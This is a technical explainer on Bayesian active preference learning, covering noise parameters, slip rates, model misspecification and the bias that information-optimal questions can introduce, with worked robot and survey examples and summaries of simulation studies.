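This is the ordinary logistic model when ε is zero and, when β is infinite, the constant slip rate model that Toubia, Hauser and Garcia assumed. β determines how quickly errors fall as the choice gets clearer, and ε is the error rate that remains. With a slip rate of 1%, a single answer can multiply the odds between two hypotheses by at most 99.

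The clear pairs in the kidney data suggest a slip rate of 1% or less. People answering a robot's questions at home probably slip more often. Boerstler and colleagues recruited people with good records on earlier surveys and excluded sessions in which participants failed an attention check. In the larger study, they also asked participants to confirm every choice.

The robot can hardly learn one owner's slip rate during a normal session, because the questions that reveal it have obvious answers and so provide no information about the owner's preferences. Even if the robot asked 20 of them, an owner who slips 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of answering them all correctly, and one who slips 1% of the time would have an 82% chance. It is better to estimate the rate from many people beforehand, as Toubia, Hauser and Garcia did with their pretest. Allowing for slips reduces the expected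 information only slightly. For an evenly split question on which β times the utility difference is 4, adding a 1% slip rate lowers it from 0.87 to 0.82 bits.

### Should the robot spend questions on the noise?

Statisticians call an unknown such as β a nuisance parameter when they need it to interpret the data but don't care about it for its own sake. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, divide the information from a question into two parts:

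total information = information about the target + information about the nuisance parameter, given the target

Here the target is the person's preferences. The two parts can favour different questions. Suppose the robot thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. It can ask a settled question, where it already knows which option the person prefers, or an open one, where it thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either option.

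| | Settled question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | 1 | 0.3 |
| Right answers if β = 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| Right answers if β = 5 | 99% | 82% |
| Information about the preferences | 0 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Information about β, given the preferences | 0.20 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Total | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |

A robot asks the open question if it counts only information about its owner's preferences, and the settled one if it also counts information about the owner's reliability. Choosing questions by total information is also imperfect, because the robot may spend much of a short session learning about reliability.

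Sloman and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated preference model. In this model, the answer depends on a stable preference, θ, and on ψ multiplied by x, a number the questioner chooses. They suggest that ψ could represent how accurately a person perceives the options. When x is zero, ψ does not affect the answer, so the question is good for learning θ and useless for learning ψ. When x is large, the opposite is true.

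Ignoring the nuisance parameter can leave the learner worse off than if it had not asked. The researchers drew 10,000 combinations of θ and ψ from the learner's prior and, for each, considered the question expected to give the most information about θ. In 25% of cases, the answer would on average move the learner's belief away from the true θ, which they call negative interference. The learner still gains on average over the whole prior, and the losses generally occur with people whose ψ is unlikely under that prior. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

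They suggest alternating between questions about the target and questions about the nuisance parameter, with some rule for when to switch. They did not test such a rule, so it is unclear from this work how many of a robot's 20 questions should be about β. They also assume that the response model has the right form and that only the values of θ and ψ are unknown.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

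*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, an earlier attempt to learn β, avoided the problem of scale by telling each person what to optimise and asking for feedback as if that goal were their own preference. The system already knew the weights, so β was the only unknown. In simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, four such practice goals with five pieces of feedback each were enough for the fitted β to work about as well as the true one.

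*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also reports a study in which seven people, aged 21 to 58, guided a simulated agent around a grid. For each of five goals, everyone answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery, which made people much less reliable at demonstrations than at comparisons. The system estimated each β from four of the goals and tried to learn the fifth, either from one kind of feedback or by actively selecting from both.

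Fitting β instead of using a default of 1 helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system selected the feedback, presumably because its choices then accounted for how unreliable the demonstrations were.

This is evidence from real people that a wrong β can spoil active selection, but it comes from only seven people pursuing assigned goals. It also concerns the choice between an easy and a hard kind of feedback, whereas a preference questioner more often has to choose between an easy and a hard comparison. A single β for all comparisons can't represent differences in reliability beyond those that follow from the utilities.

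### A separate β for each feature

Merker and colleagues go further still. In their model, as mentioned earlier, each feature has its own β on each question:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (Aₗ − Bₗ)))

The sum runs over the features, and Aₗ and Bₗ are the two options' values on feature l.

This makes the problem of scale much worse, because each weight now appears only in a product with its own β. Someone who cares about the laptop but never looked at it gives the same answers as someone who looked and doesn't care. Fixing the length of the weight vector no longer helps, since almost any set of weights can fit the answers if the βs are adjusted. So the robot doesn't try to infer the βs. It tells the person which features to focus on, then assumes a normal β for those features and zero for the rest. If it doesn't tell them, it assumes the same β for every feature.

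A robot can ask people to behave as its model assumes, instead of using the usual remedy of fitting the model to them. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who chose between movements of a simulated arm carrying coffee. Each person answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without an explanation and with and without a corrected prior. Explanations significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001), as did the corrected prior, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload with an explanation, though they did not significantly prefer to have one.

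The researchers told the participants what the task's four objectives were, and told the robot which feature the earlier teaching had neglected. Normally the robot would have to work out the neglected feature itself, and the participants would bring their own priorities. It is also uncertain whether people ignored the other features. One participant said that they liked to balance the features themselves, and another was unsure how much priority to give the one the robot had named. If people keep balancing the features, a β of zero on the others is wrong.

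In the simulations, people did ignore the other features, as assumed. But when the earlier teaching had neglected one feature, explanations helped only for the first few questions, and then performance declined. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to trade it off against the others. As that feature's weight grew, the cap on the length of the weight vector forced the other weights to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention once the robot has resolved its uncertainty about the neglected feature, but they have not yet tested when or how to do that.

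### What a fitted β cannot repair

β multiplies the whole utility difference. Changing it makes every prediction more or less confident, but it can't turn a prediction round.

The flat-hunter from earlier avoids nightclubs, but the system has no feature for noise. Suppose the flat-hunter never makes a mistake and the system has the right weights for rent and commuting. It calculates a utility difference of 1 for every pair, but a nightclub reverses the choice on a fifth of them. The best-fitting β is then ln 4, or about 1.4, the same as for someone who answers wrongly 20% of the time. This makes the system too uncertain about the pairs without a nightclub, and it still predicts the wrong choice on the others.

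Repeating questions would expose the difference. A β of 1.4 implies that a second answer will contradict the first 32% of the time. The flat-hunter never contradicts the first answer, so the "noise" must come from something the utility function leaves out.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested how far a fitted β could compensate for other errors in the model, using simulated people with systematic biases. When these people were short-sighted or fixed on the most intense moments, fitting β to their demonstrations worked better than assuming a β of 1, but often much worse than a system given the true bias. Fitting β gave no improvement when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. In that case, the best β also varied between goals, so a value estimated on a practice goal was a poor guide to the next.

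A close fit didn't guarantee success either. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model could match their behaviour well, but it matched about equally well whichever goal the system assumed. The system therefore couldn't identify the right goal even when it knew β.

The 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues included people who decided with a small decision tree while the system assumed a weighted sum. Even the best weighted sum then had a fairly high error rate, and when the mismatch was large, actively chosen questions were no more efficient than random ones. Sloman and colleagues also distinguish an error in the form of the model, which remains however many questions the robot asks, from a mistaken belief about a nuisance parameter, which more data can correct.

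## Why can asking more questions lead to the wrong preferences?

If a system's model of how people answer questions is wrong, then as it collects answers, it will assign almost all probability to the parameter values that fit them best. Those values depend on which questions it asked, so two systems could ask the same person different mixes of questions for a year and end up strongly favoring different preferences.

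### Where the belief settles

Suppose a person picks option A on some question with probability p, and the model predicts a probability of q. Statisticians measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the prediction is exact and grows as the prediction gets worse. It also determines how fast the system's beliefs change. If one setting of the parameters has an average divergence 0.1 bits lower than another, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first setting by about 2^0.1 on average, an increase of about 7%. After 100 questions, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1,000.

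The belief therefore heads for the best-fitting parameter:

θ*(g) = the θ that minimises Σₓ g(x) · D(f(x) ‖ m(x, θ))

As before, f(x) is the real distribution of answers to question x, and m(x, θ) is the model's prediction. The new term, g(x), is the design distribution, meaning the share of all questions that are x. If the model is right, the true θ makes every divergence zero, whatever g is. If the model is wrong, fitting one question better usually means fitting another worse, and g determines how much weight each question gets.

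*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that estimates from a wrong model still converge to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. It also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid. For Bayesian learners, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates around the points with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, even in models with infinitely many parameters.

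There may be more than one such point. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior is then confined to a set of points and may never settle within it. This can happen with the owner who answers at random while watching television. The robot's two hypotheses, "in a hurry" and "careful", fit random answers equally badly, so the odds between them wander, rising or falling by a factor of 7.4 with each answer. After 100 answers, there is about a 76% chance that the robot favors one hypothesis by nearly 3,000 to 1 or more. If it keeps asking, it will eventually become just as sure of the other.

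### A straight line through a curve

The effect of the design is easiest to see with numerical answers. Suppose each answer is y = x² plus random noise of constant size, for x between 0 and 1, but the system assumes a straight line through the origin, y = bx. Sloman and colleagues use the same curve and line to illustrate the combined effect of a wrong model and unrepresentative questions.

With this kind of noise, minimising the divergence amounts to minimising the squared error, and the best-fitting slope is

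b = (average of x³) / (average of x²)

where the averages run over the points the system asked about. If the points are evenly spread, b is (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75. If every point is at x = 1, b is 1, and if every point is at 0.5, b is 0.5.

Information gain is highest at x = 1, the far end of the range, because a change in b moves the prediction at x by x times as much while the noise stays the same. The most informative design therefore asks every question there. The table compares how well each slope predicts the curve over the whole range.

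| Points asked about | Fitted slope b | Mean squared error over 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| All at x = 1 (most informative) | 1 | 0.033 |
| All at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.033 |

No straight line through the origin can have an error below 0.0125, so 0.0125 of the error comes from the model. The choice of questions adds the other 0.021, which is the active learning bias. This bias depends on the target distribution. If the system only had to predict y at x = 1, the concentrated design would be better.

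The system's measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a system that starts with a very vague prior and asks 100 questions at x = 1 will estimate a slope of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With evenly spread points, it would estimate 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The more informative design does reduce the uncertainty, but its estimate is 25 standard deviations away from the best slope for the whole range. The line also fits the answers at x = 1 perfectly, but so would a parabola or anything else that passes through that point. Someone looking at the evenly spread answers could see the curve.

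If the truth is a straight line, the best-fitting slope is the same wherever the points fall. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that the slope depends on where the points fall once the truth is curved, and that the estimated slope then varies from one random set of points to the next even without noise. In the example, ten random points would give slopes with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Two robots could therefore ask the same perfectly consistent person different random questions and disagree about the weights.

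### A preference with diminishing returns

Preferences often have this kind of curve. The robot's owner may care a lot about the first 10 centimetres between its arm and the wine glasses, and much less about the fourth 10. Suppose the owner would wait an extra 10 seconds for 10 centimetres of clearance and an extra 20 seconds for 40 centimetres, and the waiting times in between follow a square-root curve. The robot assumes a weighted sum, in which each centimetre is worth the same number of seconds, w.

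For simplicity, suppose the robot considers only w = 0.5 and w = 1, with equal probability. It can ask either whether the owner would accept a 30-second delay for 40 centimetres of clearance or whether they would accept a 7.5-second delay for 10 centimetres. The owner follows Boltzmann choice with a β of 0.4 per second. The robot's model uses the same choice rule and β, so its only error is the shape it assumes for the utility function.

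| | 40 cm for 30 seconds | 10 cm for 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| What the clearance is worth to the owner | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Chance that the owner accepts | 2% | 73% |
| Prediction if w = 0.5 | 2% | 27% |
| Prediction if w = 1 | 98% | 73% |
| Expected information gain | 0.87 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Typical effect of an answer on the odds | 47 times higher for w = 0.5 | 1.6 times higher for w = 1 |

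The robot keeps asking about 40 centimetres however its belief changes, because the predictions for that question always differ more than those for 10 centimetres. After five answers, the odds typically favour w = 0.5 by more than 200 million to one. If it had asked only about 10 centimetres, it would have become equally sure of w = 1, though more slowly. If it asked a mix of both questions, it would need to ask about 10 centimetres more than eight times as often as about 40 to end up at w = 1.

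Considering every possible value of w would not help. On questions about 40 centimetres, w = 0.5 predicts the owner's answers exactly, so the divergence is zero and the robot's belief settles on that value. But when the robot has to choose between brushing past the glasses and taking 7.5 seconds longer to leave 10 centimetres of clearance, it values the clearance at only 5 seconds, so it brushes past, against its owner's wishes.

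A more varied set of questions would help only partly. If the owner gave the longest acceptable wait for clearances spread evenly between 0 and 40 centimetres, the best-fitting w would be 0.6. The typical error in predicted waiting time would fall from about 3.7 seconds to 2.8, but the robot would still value 10 centimetres at only 6 seconds and brush past the glasses. No value of w is true for this owner, and how well a value works depends on the set of choices.

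The same thing can happen with any feature whose value levels off, such as the size of a flat or the length of a holiday. Under a linear utility, options that differ a lot on the feature look the most informative, so the system learns the average value per unit over large changes and applies it to small ones. Sloman and colleagues also found active learning bias in simulated choices between gambles when the system assumed classical expected utility and the simulated people did not follow it.

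### One slip and the questions that follow it

In the clearance example, the robot would have asked the same question whatever the owner said. When the next question depends on earlier answers, an early mistake can affect which questions the robot asks later.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which assumes a β of 10 when its owner's β is 1, starts with even odds between "careful" and "in a hurry". The owner is careful but picks the fast movement by mistake on a question with a utility difference of 3. The odds shift by a factor of e³⁰ toward "in a hurry", which leaves "careful" with a probability of about one in ten trillion.

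Repeating the question would probably fix this, because the owner would answer correctly 95% of the time and one correct answer would bring the odds back to even. But the robot has almost no uncertainty left for that question to reduce. The expected gain from asking again is less than a hundred-billionth of a bit, so almost any other question scores higher. The robot might instead ask whether the owner prefers fast or very fast movements, and use the answers to work out the exact speed that suits a hurried person. It might also stop asking questions, under the stopping rules described earlier.

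Later answers can correct the mistake, but slowly. Suppose the remaining questions have a utility difference of 0.3 under both hypotheses. The robot shifts the odds by a factor of e³ after each answer, so it needs ten more right answers than wrong ones to return to even. At a β of 1, the owner answers such questions correctly only 57% of the time, so this would take about 67 questions on average. If the two hypotheses predict the same answers to everything the robot asks, the robot will never recover.

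Adaptive exams have a similar problem. A computerised adaptive test usually follows a wrong answer with an easier question. An able student will get that one right, but so will many average students, so the estimate of the student's ability rises only a little. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that early mistakes by able students can lead the test to underestimate their ability considerably, even with 45 questions. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Rulison and Loken also found that the bias shrank when the model allowed even the ablest students a small chance of error.

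That allowance works like the slip rate ε. With a slip rate of 1%, the robot would be at most 99% sure after its owner's mistake, and asking the question again would score about 0.06 bits. The robot might ask other questions first, but it would return to this one once the others scored less than that.

Economists have a general theory of learners whose beliefs determine their actions and whose actions determine what they see next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies such a learner with a wrong model and notes that its actions sometimes never converge. A preference questioner is a learner of this kind, and its actions are the questions it asks. Its belief moves toward the best-fitting parameter, but that parameter depends on the design distribution, which depends on the current belief, so the best-fitting parameter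 changes as the belief does.

### Is adaptation itself at fault?

Using earlier answers to choose later questions is not necessarily the cause. Market researchers debated this in the 2000s over Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a survey method from Sawtooth Software. In ACA, customers first say how much each feature matters to them. They then see pairs of products and rate how strongly they prefer one over the other. ACA uses their earlier answers to choose each new pair so that the two products have almost equal predicted value to the customer.

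Hauser and Toubia argued that this rule makes features look more valuable than they are. They compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The pair with the smallest predicted difference is likely to be one whose difference was underestimated because of errors in earlier answers. On average, the customer then reports a larger difference than ACA predicted, and ACA tends to raise its estimates.

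A proof for a product with two features shows how asking more questions can lead to the wrong preferences. Suppose a handle is worth 30 points to a customer and a logo 20, and each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The survey first asks how much more one feature is worth than the other, then asks for the value of whichever seems to be worth less. It adds the difference from the first answer to estimate the value of the other feature. When an error makes the handle seem less valuable, which happens 31% of the time, the survey asks about the handle and, on average, overestimates the logo. Otherwise, it asks about the logo and, on average, overestimates the handle. Averaged over many repetitions, both estimates are about 7 points too high, which is 23% of the handle's value and 35% of the logo's.

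In a larger simulation, 1,000 identical customers each answered 20 questions about ten features of a laptop bag. The estimates were 11 to 18% too high, and the bias was proportionally larger for the less valuable features. The proportional bias was large for price, so estimated willingness to pay for most other features was too low. The most valuable feature was worth $150 to the customers, but the estimate was $142, so a company that could make it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

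Hauser and Toubia then ran further simulations to isolate the cause. With true values between 0 and 100, the average bias was 4.21 points when the survey balanced the pairs and 0.11 when it did not. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so asking more questions made the estimates worse for a while even though the model was right. One test kept the questions that ACA had chosen but replaced the customers' errors with new ones, as if other customers with the same tastes had answered the same survey. The bias disappeared, which showed that it came from the link between the questions and the errors that had led to them, not from the questions themselves.

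The same test gives a different result for the x² example. Drawing new errors at x = 1 would still produce a slope of 1, because that bias comes from where the questions are placed.

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed a survey of real people, in which 80 participants answered ACA questions and 88 answered a fixed set. After 16 questions each, the estimated values were 42% higher on average in the ACA group. The handle's estimated value was about $28 in one group and $16 in the other, so the two sets of questions would lead to opposite decisions about a $20 handle.

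The winner's curse probably explains only part of this difference. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, its effect was about 12 to 18%. The estimates for three of the ten features were lower in the ACA group, and the less valuable features did not show a significantly larger proportional bias. The two groups may also have had slightly different tastes. Another possible cause, suggested by Green and colleagues in 1991, is that people try to use the whole rating scale, so someone who sees only closely matched pairs would exaggerate small differences. The response model would then be wrong, because the rating for a given difference in utility would depend on the other questions in the survey.

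ACA's balancing rule also differs from maximising information. When people give ratings and the noise is constant, a balanced pair is inefficient, and Hauser and Toubia calculated that ACA lost 26.5% of the efficiency of a fixed design. Sloman and colleagues point out that the EIG of a question in this kind of linear model does not depend on earlier answers, so a system could choose its whole survey in advance. The questions would then not depend on the errors, so there would be no winner's curse. The questions in the x² example are of this type, and they still lead to the wrong slope.

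For choices between options, EIG does depend on earlier answers. Hauser and Toubia compared one polyhedral adaptive method for choice questions with a fixed design and found no significant difference in bias between features of high and low value. This is reassuring about adaptive choice questions, but the simulated customers answered with logistic noise, so the study didn't test what happens when the response model is wrong.

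### Why a Bayesian can ignore how the questions arose

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that anyone who follows the likelihood principle can ignore the link between questions and errors. Under this principle, the likelihood function contains all the information that the data provide about the parameters. Bayesian updating follows the principle automatically.

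Their argument is short. After two questions, the probability of everything that happened is

P(a₁ | q₁, w) · P(q₂ | q₁, a₁) · P(a₂ | q₂, w)

where q₁ and q₂ are the questions, a₁ and a₂ are the answers, and w is the person's weights. The middle term is the rule for choosing the next question. The system applies this rule to the earlier question and answer, which it knows, so the term is the same for every w and cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior is exactly what it would have been if someone had picked the same two questions in advance.

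This doesn't contradict Hauser and Toubia's proof, because the two analyses average over different things. Hauser and Toubia fix one customer's true values and show that the estimates are too high on average across repeated surveys with new errors. A Bayesian fixes the answers and averages over the customers who might have given them. If the prior and the response model are right, the average true value among those customers equals the posterior mean, so the posterior mean needs no correction. A robot with one owner and one set of answers is in the Bayesian's position.

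The cancellation occurs only if the system uses all the answers that influenced its choice of questions. In an example from Hauser and Toubia, customers vary in how much they value two features, with both values spread evenly and independently between 20 and 80, and everyone answers without error. Each customer first answers questions that reveal the difference between their two values, then answers a direct question about the lower one. Because the direct question is always about the lower value, the answers to it average 40, although the true average is 50. An analyst who uses only these answers will get the wrong average however many customers take part, but can correct it by using the earlier answers to work out both values for every customer.

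Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument from ratings to choices and tested it in a simulation. They offered 10,000 simulated people 16 menus of transport plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system chose the others from each person's earlier choices. The average person valued access to public transport at $100 a month. The researchers estimated this value at $98.50 when they used all 16 menus, and at $191 when they left out the two random menus and used only the third. The error shrank as they added later menus, but some other estimates were still off after the sixteenth.

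Danaf and colleagues suggest that Hauser and Toubia's simulated bias arose in this way, because the analysis left out the customers' initial statements about each feature. The technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* confirms that, in the simulation of 1,000 identical customers, ACA used those statements to choose the questions but the estimates left them out. The omission can't be the whole explanation, though, because the proof for two features uses every answer and still shows a bias over repeated surveys.

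### What the reply takes for granted

The terms that remain after the cancellation, P(a₁ | q₁, w) and P(a₂ | q₂, w), are the response model. If this model is wrong, the rule for choosing questions still cancels, and the system still applies Bayes' rule correctly. But its belief now moves toward the best-fitting parameter, which depends on the design distribution set by the rule for choosing questions.

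The robot that asked about clearances meets every condition in the reply. It used all of its data, its updates were exact, and its choice of questions didn't depend on the answers. It still became certain that a centimetre was worth half a second, whereas questions about 10 centimetres would have convinced it that a centimetre was worth a full second. The likelihood principle covers how to learn from a given set of answers under a given model, so following it doesn't prevent errors when the questions fail to reveal the model's faults.

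Danaf and colleagues state that their analysis requires a correctly specified model of behaviour and, in its basic form, preferences that stay the same throughout. Correct specification also matters in regression generally. Analysts usually treat the values of the explanatory variables as fixed, on the grounds that their distribution carries no information about the parameters. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that ignoring this distribution is "perilous under misspecification", because the parameters of the best-fitting line then depend on it.

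One of Hauser and Toubia's simulations shows how a wrong likelihood can bias the estimates. They gave the customers different tastes but fitted a single regression to everyone's answers, as if all of them had the same weights. The estimated values averaged 32.2, while the true average was 54.6. According to the technical appendix, replacing the customers' errors with new ones hardly changed the estimate, which was then 31.8. When the researchers kept the questions but drew new customers, it rose to 55.6. The bias arose because the regression ignored differences between customers that had affected which questions each one received. With a fixed survey, the same regression would have been roughly right on average, so in this case the simplification caused a large error only because the questions were adaptive.

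It therefore matters more whether a preference questioner's conclusions depend on which questions it asked than whether those questions depended on earlier answers. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes defining misspecification by this dependence, so that a model is wrong if its best-fitting parameters change with the distribution of the explanatory variables. To check for this, the robot could estimate w once from questions about small clearances and once from questions about large ones. If the two estimates differed by more than noise could explain, no single w would describe its owner.

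This check requires answers to both kinds of question, but a robot that only maximises information may have asked only one kind. Reweighting the answers to resemble the target distribution has the same limitation, because it cannot replace the missing answers to questions the robot never asked.

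## How do information-optimal questions compare with random ones when the model is wrong?

If a system draws its questions at random from the target distribution, its belief settles on the parameters that best predict the choices it will later face, but this may take a long time because many random questions provide little information. Information-optimal questions are quicker when the model is right, but when it is wrong they can lead to parameters that predict those choices less well, because the best-fitting parameters depend on the distribution of questions asked. Researchers have compared the two approaches in simulated preference learning and in AI training, with mixed results.

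### Gambles and the wrong theory of risk

Sloman and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing whether to accept a gamble, such as a 50% chance of winning $20 and a 50% chance of losing $15. People who refused neither won nor lost anything. The study used 200 randomly generated gambles, and the target distribution gave each one equal weight.

The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of choice under risk. In the version they used, a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise loses L is worth

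V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · L^α

The learner had to find α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 every dollar counts equally, and at lower values each extra dollar counts for less. V is the utility difference between accepting and refusing, and the answers follow Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory instead, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 and which describes real choices better. For these gambles, the theory gives

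V = w(p) · G^α − w(1 − p) · Λ · L^α

Losses weigh Λ times as much as gains of the same size, with Λ between 1 and 2 in the simulations. The function w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ) replaces the true probability p with the weight people give it. When γ is 0.5, for example, a 5% chance counts as 18% and a 50% chance as 43%. The learner had the right β, so it was wrong only about how people value gambles.

Suppose a person has an α of 0.5, a γ of 0.5 and a Λ of 1.5, and the learner initially treats every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

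| | 50% chance of $20, otherwise lose $15 | 5% chance of $100, otherwise lose $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person accepts | 36% | 64% |
| Prediction at α = 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| Expected information gain at the start | 0.055 bits | 0.165 bits |
| Best-fitting α if the learner asks only this | 0 | 0.74 |

The long shot is expected to give three times as much information as the even bet. If the learner asked only about long shots like this one, it would settle on an α of 0.74 and predict that the person accepts the even bet 71% of the time, twice the real rate. Asking only about the even bet would be no better, because the learner would settle on an α of 0 and predict that the person accepts the long shot 29% of the time. No α fits both bets, because in this simplified version of the theory everyone is at least as likely to accept as to refuse an even bet in which the gain exceeds the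 loss.

Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. They scored the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the simulated person's answers on all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, both ways of choosing questions came close to the best possible score, and information-optimal questions got there faster. When they followed prospect theory, information-optimal questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The learner was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the wrong model caused the worse predictions.

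### How wrong is the model?

To study the size of the effect, the researchers defined the degree of misspecification as the average divergence between the real answers and the best-fitting model:

Σₓ t(x) · D(f(x) ‖ m(x, θ*))

Here t(x) is the share of question x in the target distribution, and θ* is the best-fitting parameter for that distribution. The measure is zero if the model is right. Active learning bias is a proportion, so a bias of 0.1 means the learner's expected loss is 10% higher than with θ*.

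Another set of experiments used numerical answers, for which the models are easier to analyse and interpret. The truth was a quadratic curve with randomly drawn coefficients, for x between 0 and 100, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. One learner assumed a straight line, one a quadratic and one a cubic. For the quadratic and cubic learners, which can both represent the truth, information-optimal questions reduced the loss faster than random ones and led to the same final loss. For the straight-line learner, which cannot represent the truth, information-optimal questions led to a higher final loss than random ones. The results are again averages over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each.

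The bias was larger in simulations where the truth was further from a straight line. The same happened when the researchers fitted a quadratic to a cubic truth. For the gambles, the bias was also generally larger when the model's error was larger, but the relationship was weaker.

Sloman and colleagues had expected this pattern because they thought a learner with a less accurate model would choose worse questions. In the polynomial experiments, though, the questions don't depend on the answers, so the straight-line learner asked the same ones however curved the true function was. Those unrepresentative questions did more harm when the model was further off. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they restricted the questions to part of the range in other ways, so it isn't unique to active learning.

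### Assuming more noise than there is

In another version of the polynomial experiments, the learner assumed the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the real value. Active learning bias disappeared, and both ways of choosing questions ended with almost the same loss. The largest degree of misspecification fell from 4.44 to 1.85, because wider predictions overlap more with the real answers.

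Assuming more noise could have reduced the bias in two ways. It could have led the learner to ask better questions, because the assumed noise affects which questions look informative, or it could have widened the learner's predictions and so reduced the effect of the same mistakes. In a control, the learner assumed the larger noise but received the questions chosen under the smaller one. The bias fell by nearly as much, so almost all of the benefit came from the wider predictions.

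This limits what the remedy can do for a robot. In the earlier x² example, a learner that asks every question at x = 1 ends up with a slope of 1 whatever noise it assumes, while the best slope for the whole range is 0.75. Its predictions over the range are on average 1.5 bits worse than with the best slope if it assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.015 bits worse if it assumes a standard deviation of 1. The extra noise therefore helps a robot that uses its estimates to decide how sure it should be, but it doesn't change the choice of a robot that only compares the utilities of two movements.

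With choices between options, the assumed noise can also change the estimate itself. In the gamble study, the researchers gave the learner a β of 0.1 when the true value was 1, which again reduced the bias. But they ran no control for this, and α affects the size of V as well as its sign, so a lower β changes which α fits best. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better estimates rather than more cautious predictions.

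Another, smaller set of simulations used yes-or-no answers. The truth was a quadratic inside a logistic formula, but the learner assumed a straight line. Information-optimal questions did worse than random ones at all three noise levels the learner assumed. The bias shrank as the assumed noise rose but never disappeared.

Sloman and colleagues recommend assuming more noise when a better model isn't available, though they acknowledge that this weakens the conclusions a researcher can draw from limited data. Setting β much too low can also make a preference questioner ask about preferences it has already inferred. All of these experiments used a fixed noise level, and the researchers left testing a learner that estimates the noise as it goes for later work.

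### Simulated moral preferences

The results of the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues were less alarming. Active learning often lost its lead over random questions but usually didn't fall far behind. In each setting, 50 simulated people compared options with 3 to 15 features. The options were described by their features, like the patients in the kidney studies. After 5 to 50 comparisons, the system predicted each person's choices on 1,000 new pairs and was scored on the share it got right.

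The researchers compared random questions with two active methods. The Bayesian method chose the pair with the highest information gain. The boundary method chose the pair closest to a tie under the current best-fitting weights. The system fitted its final weights in the same way for all three methods. When people had stable, linear preferences and made no mistakes, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

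The active methods' advantage over random questions depended on how far people departed from a weighted sum. When people decided with a small decision tree, the Bayesian method did slightly better than random questions after 30 comparisons if there were many features. With few features, both active methods did the same as or worse than random questions. When the weight of one feature depended on another, as when a patient's number of dependants matters more if the patient is young, the active methods could still do better than random questions after 30 comparisons if there were few such interactions relative to the number of features. When people used features that the system didn't have, the advantage shrank as the number of missing features grew.

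It isn't obvious why a wrong model did clear harm in the gamble study but here mostly just removed the advantage of information-optimal questions. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Keswani and colleagues counted only whether each predicted choice was right, while the logarithmic score in the gamble study also penalises overconfidence. The gamble learner also had just one number to estimate, so after 100 questions it could gain little from learning faster. Keswani and colleagues' learner had to estimate 10 or 15 weights from at most 50 answers, and a lack of data may still have caused much of its error. Informative questions can reduce that kind of error.

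When preferences changed partway through a session, the active methods could do no better than random questions. In these simulations, each person changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people began to rely only on the feature that had mattered most to them. With five features and a change at question 10, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about 10 more questions. With ten features and a change at question 20 or 30, both active methods stayed level with random questions or below them for the rest of the session. Both recovered well when the change was smaller, for example when people kept their four most important features. Old answers hurt both random and active questioning by remaining in the data, but they also hurt an active learner by influencing which questions it asks next.

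### Noise in the answers and noise in the preferences

Keswani and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise described earlier. To simulate response noise, they added a random error of the same typical size to the utility difference on every question. The Bayesian method kept its lead over random questions even at high noise levels. At a noise setting of 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary method lost its lead as the noise grew, perhaps because it picks close calls without accounting for the mistakes people make on them.

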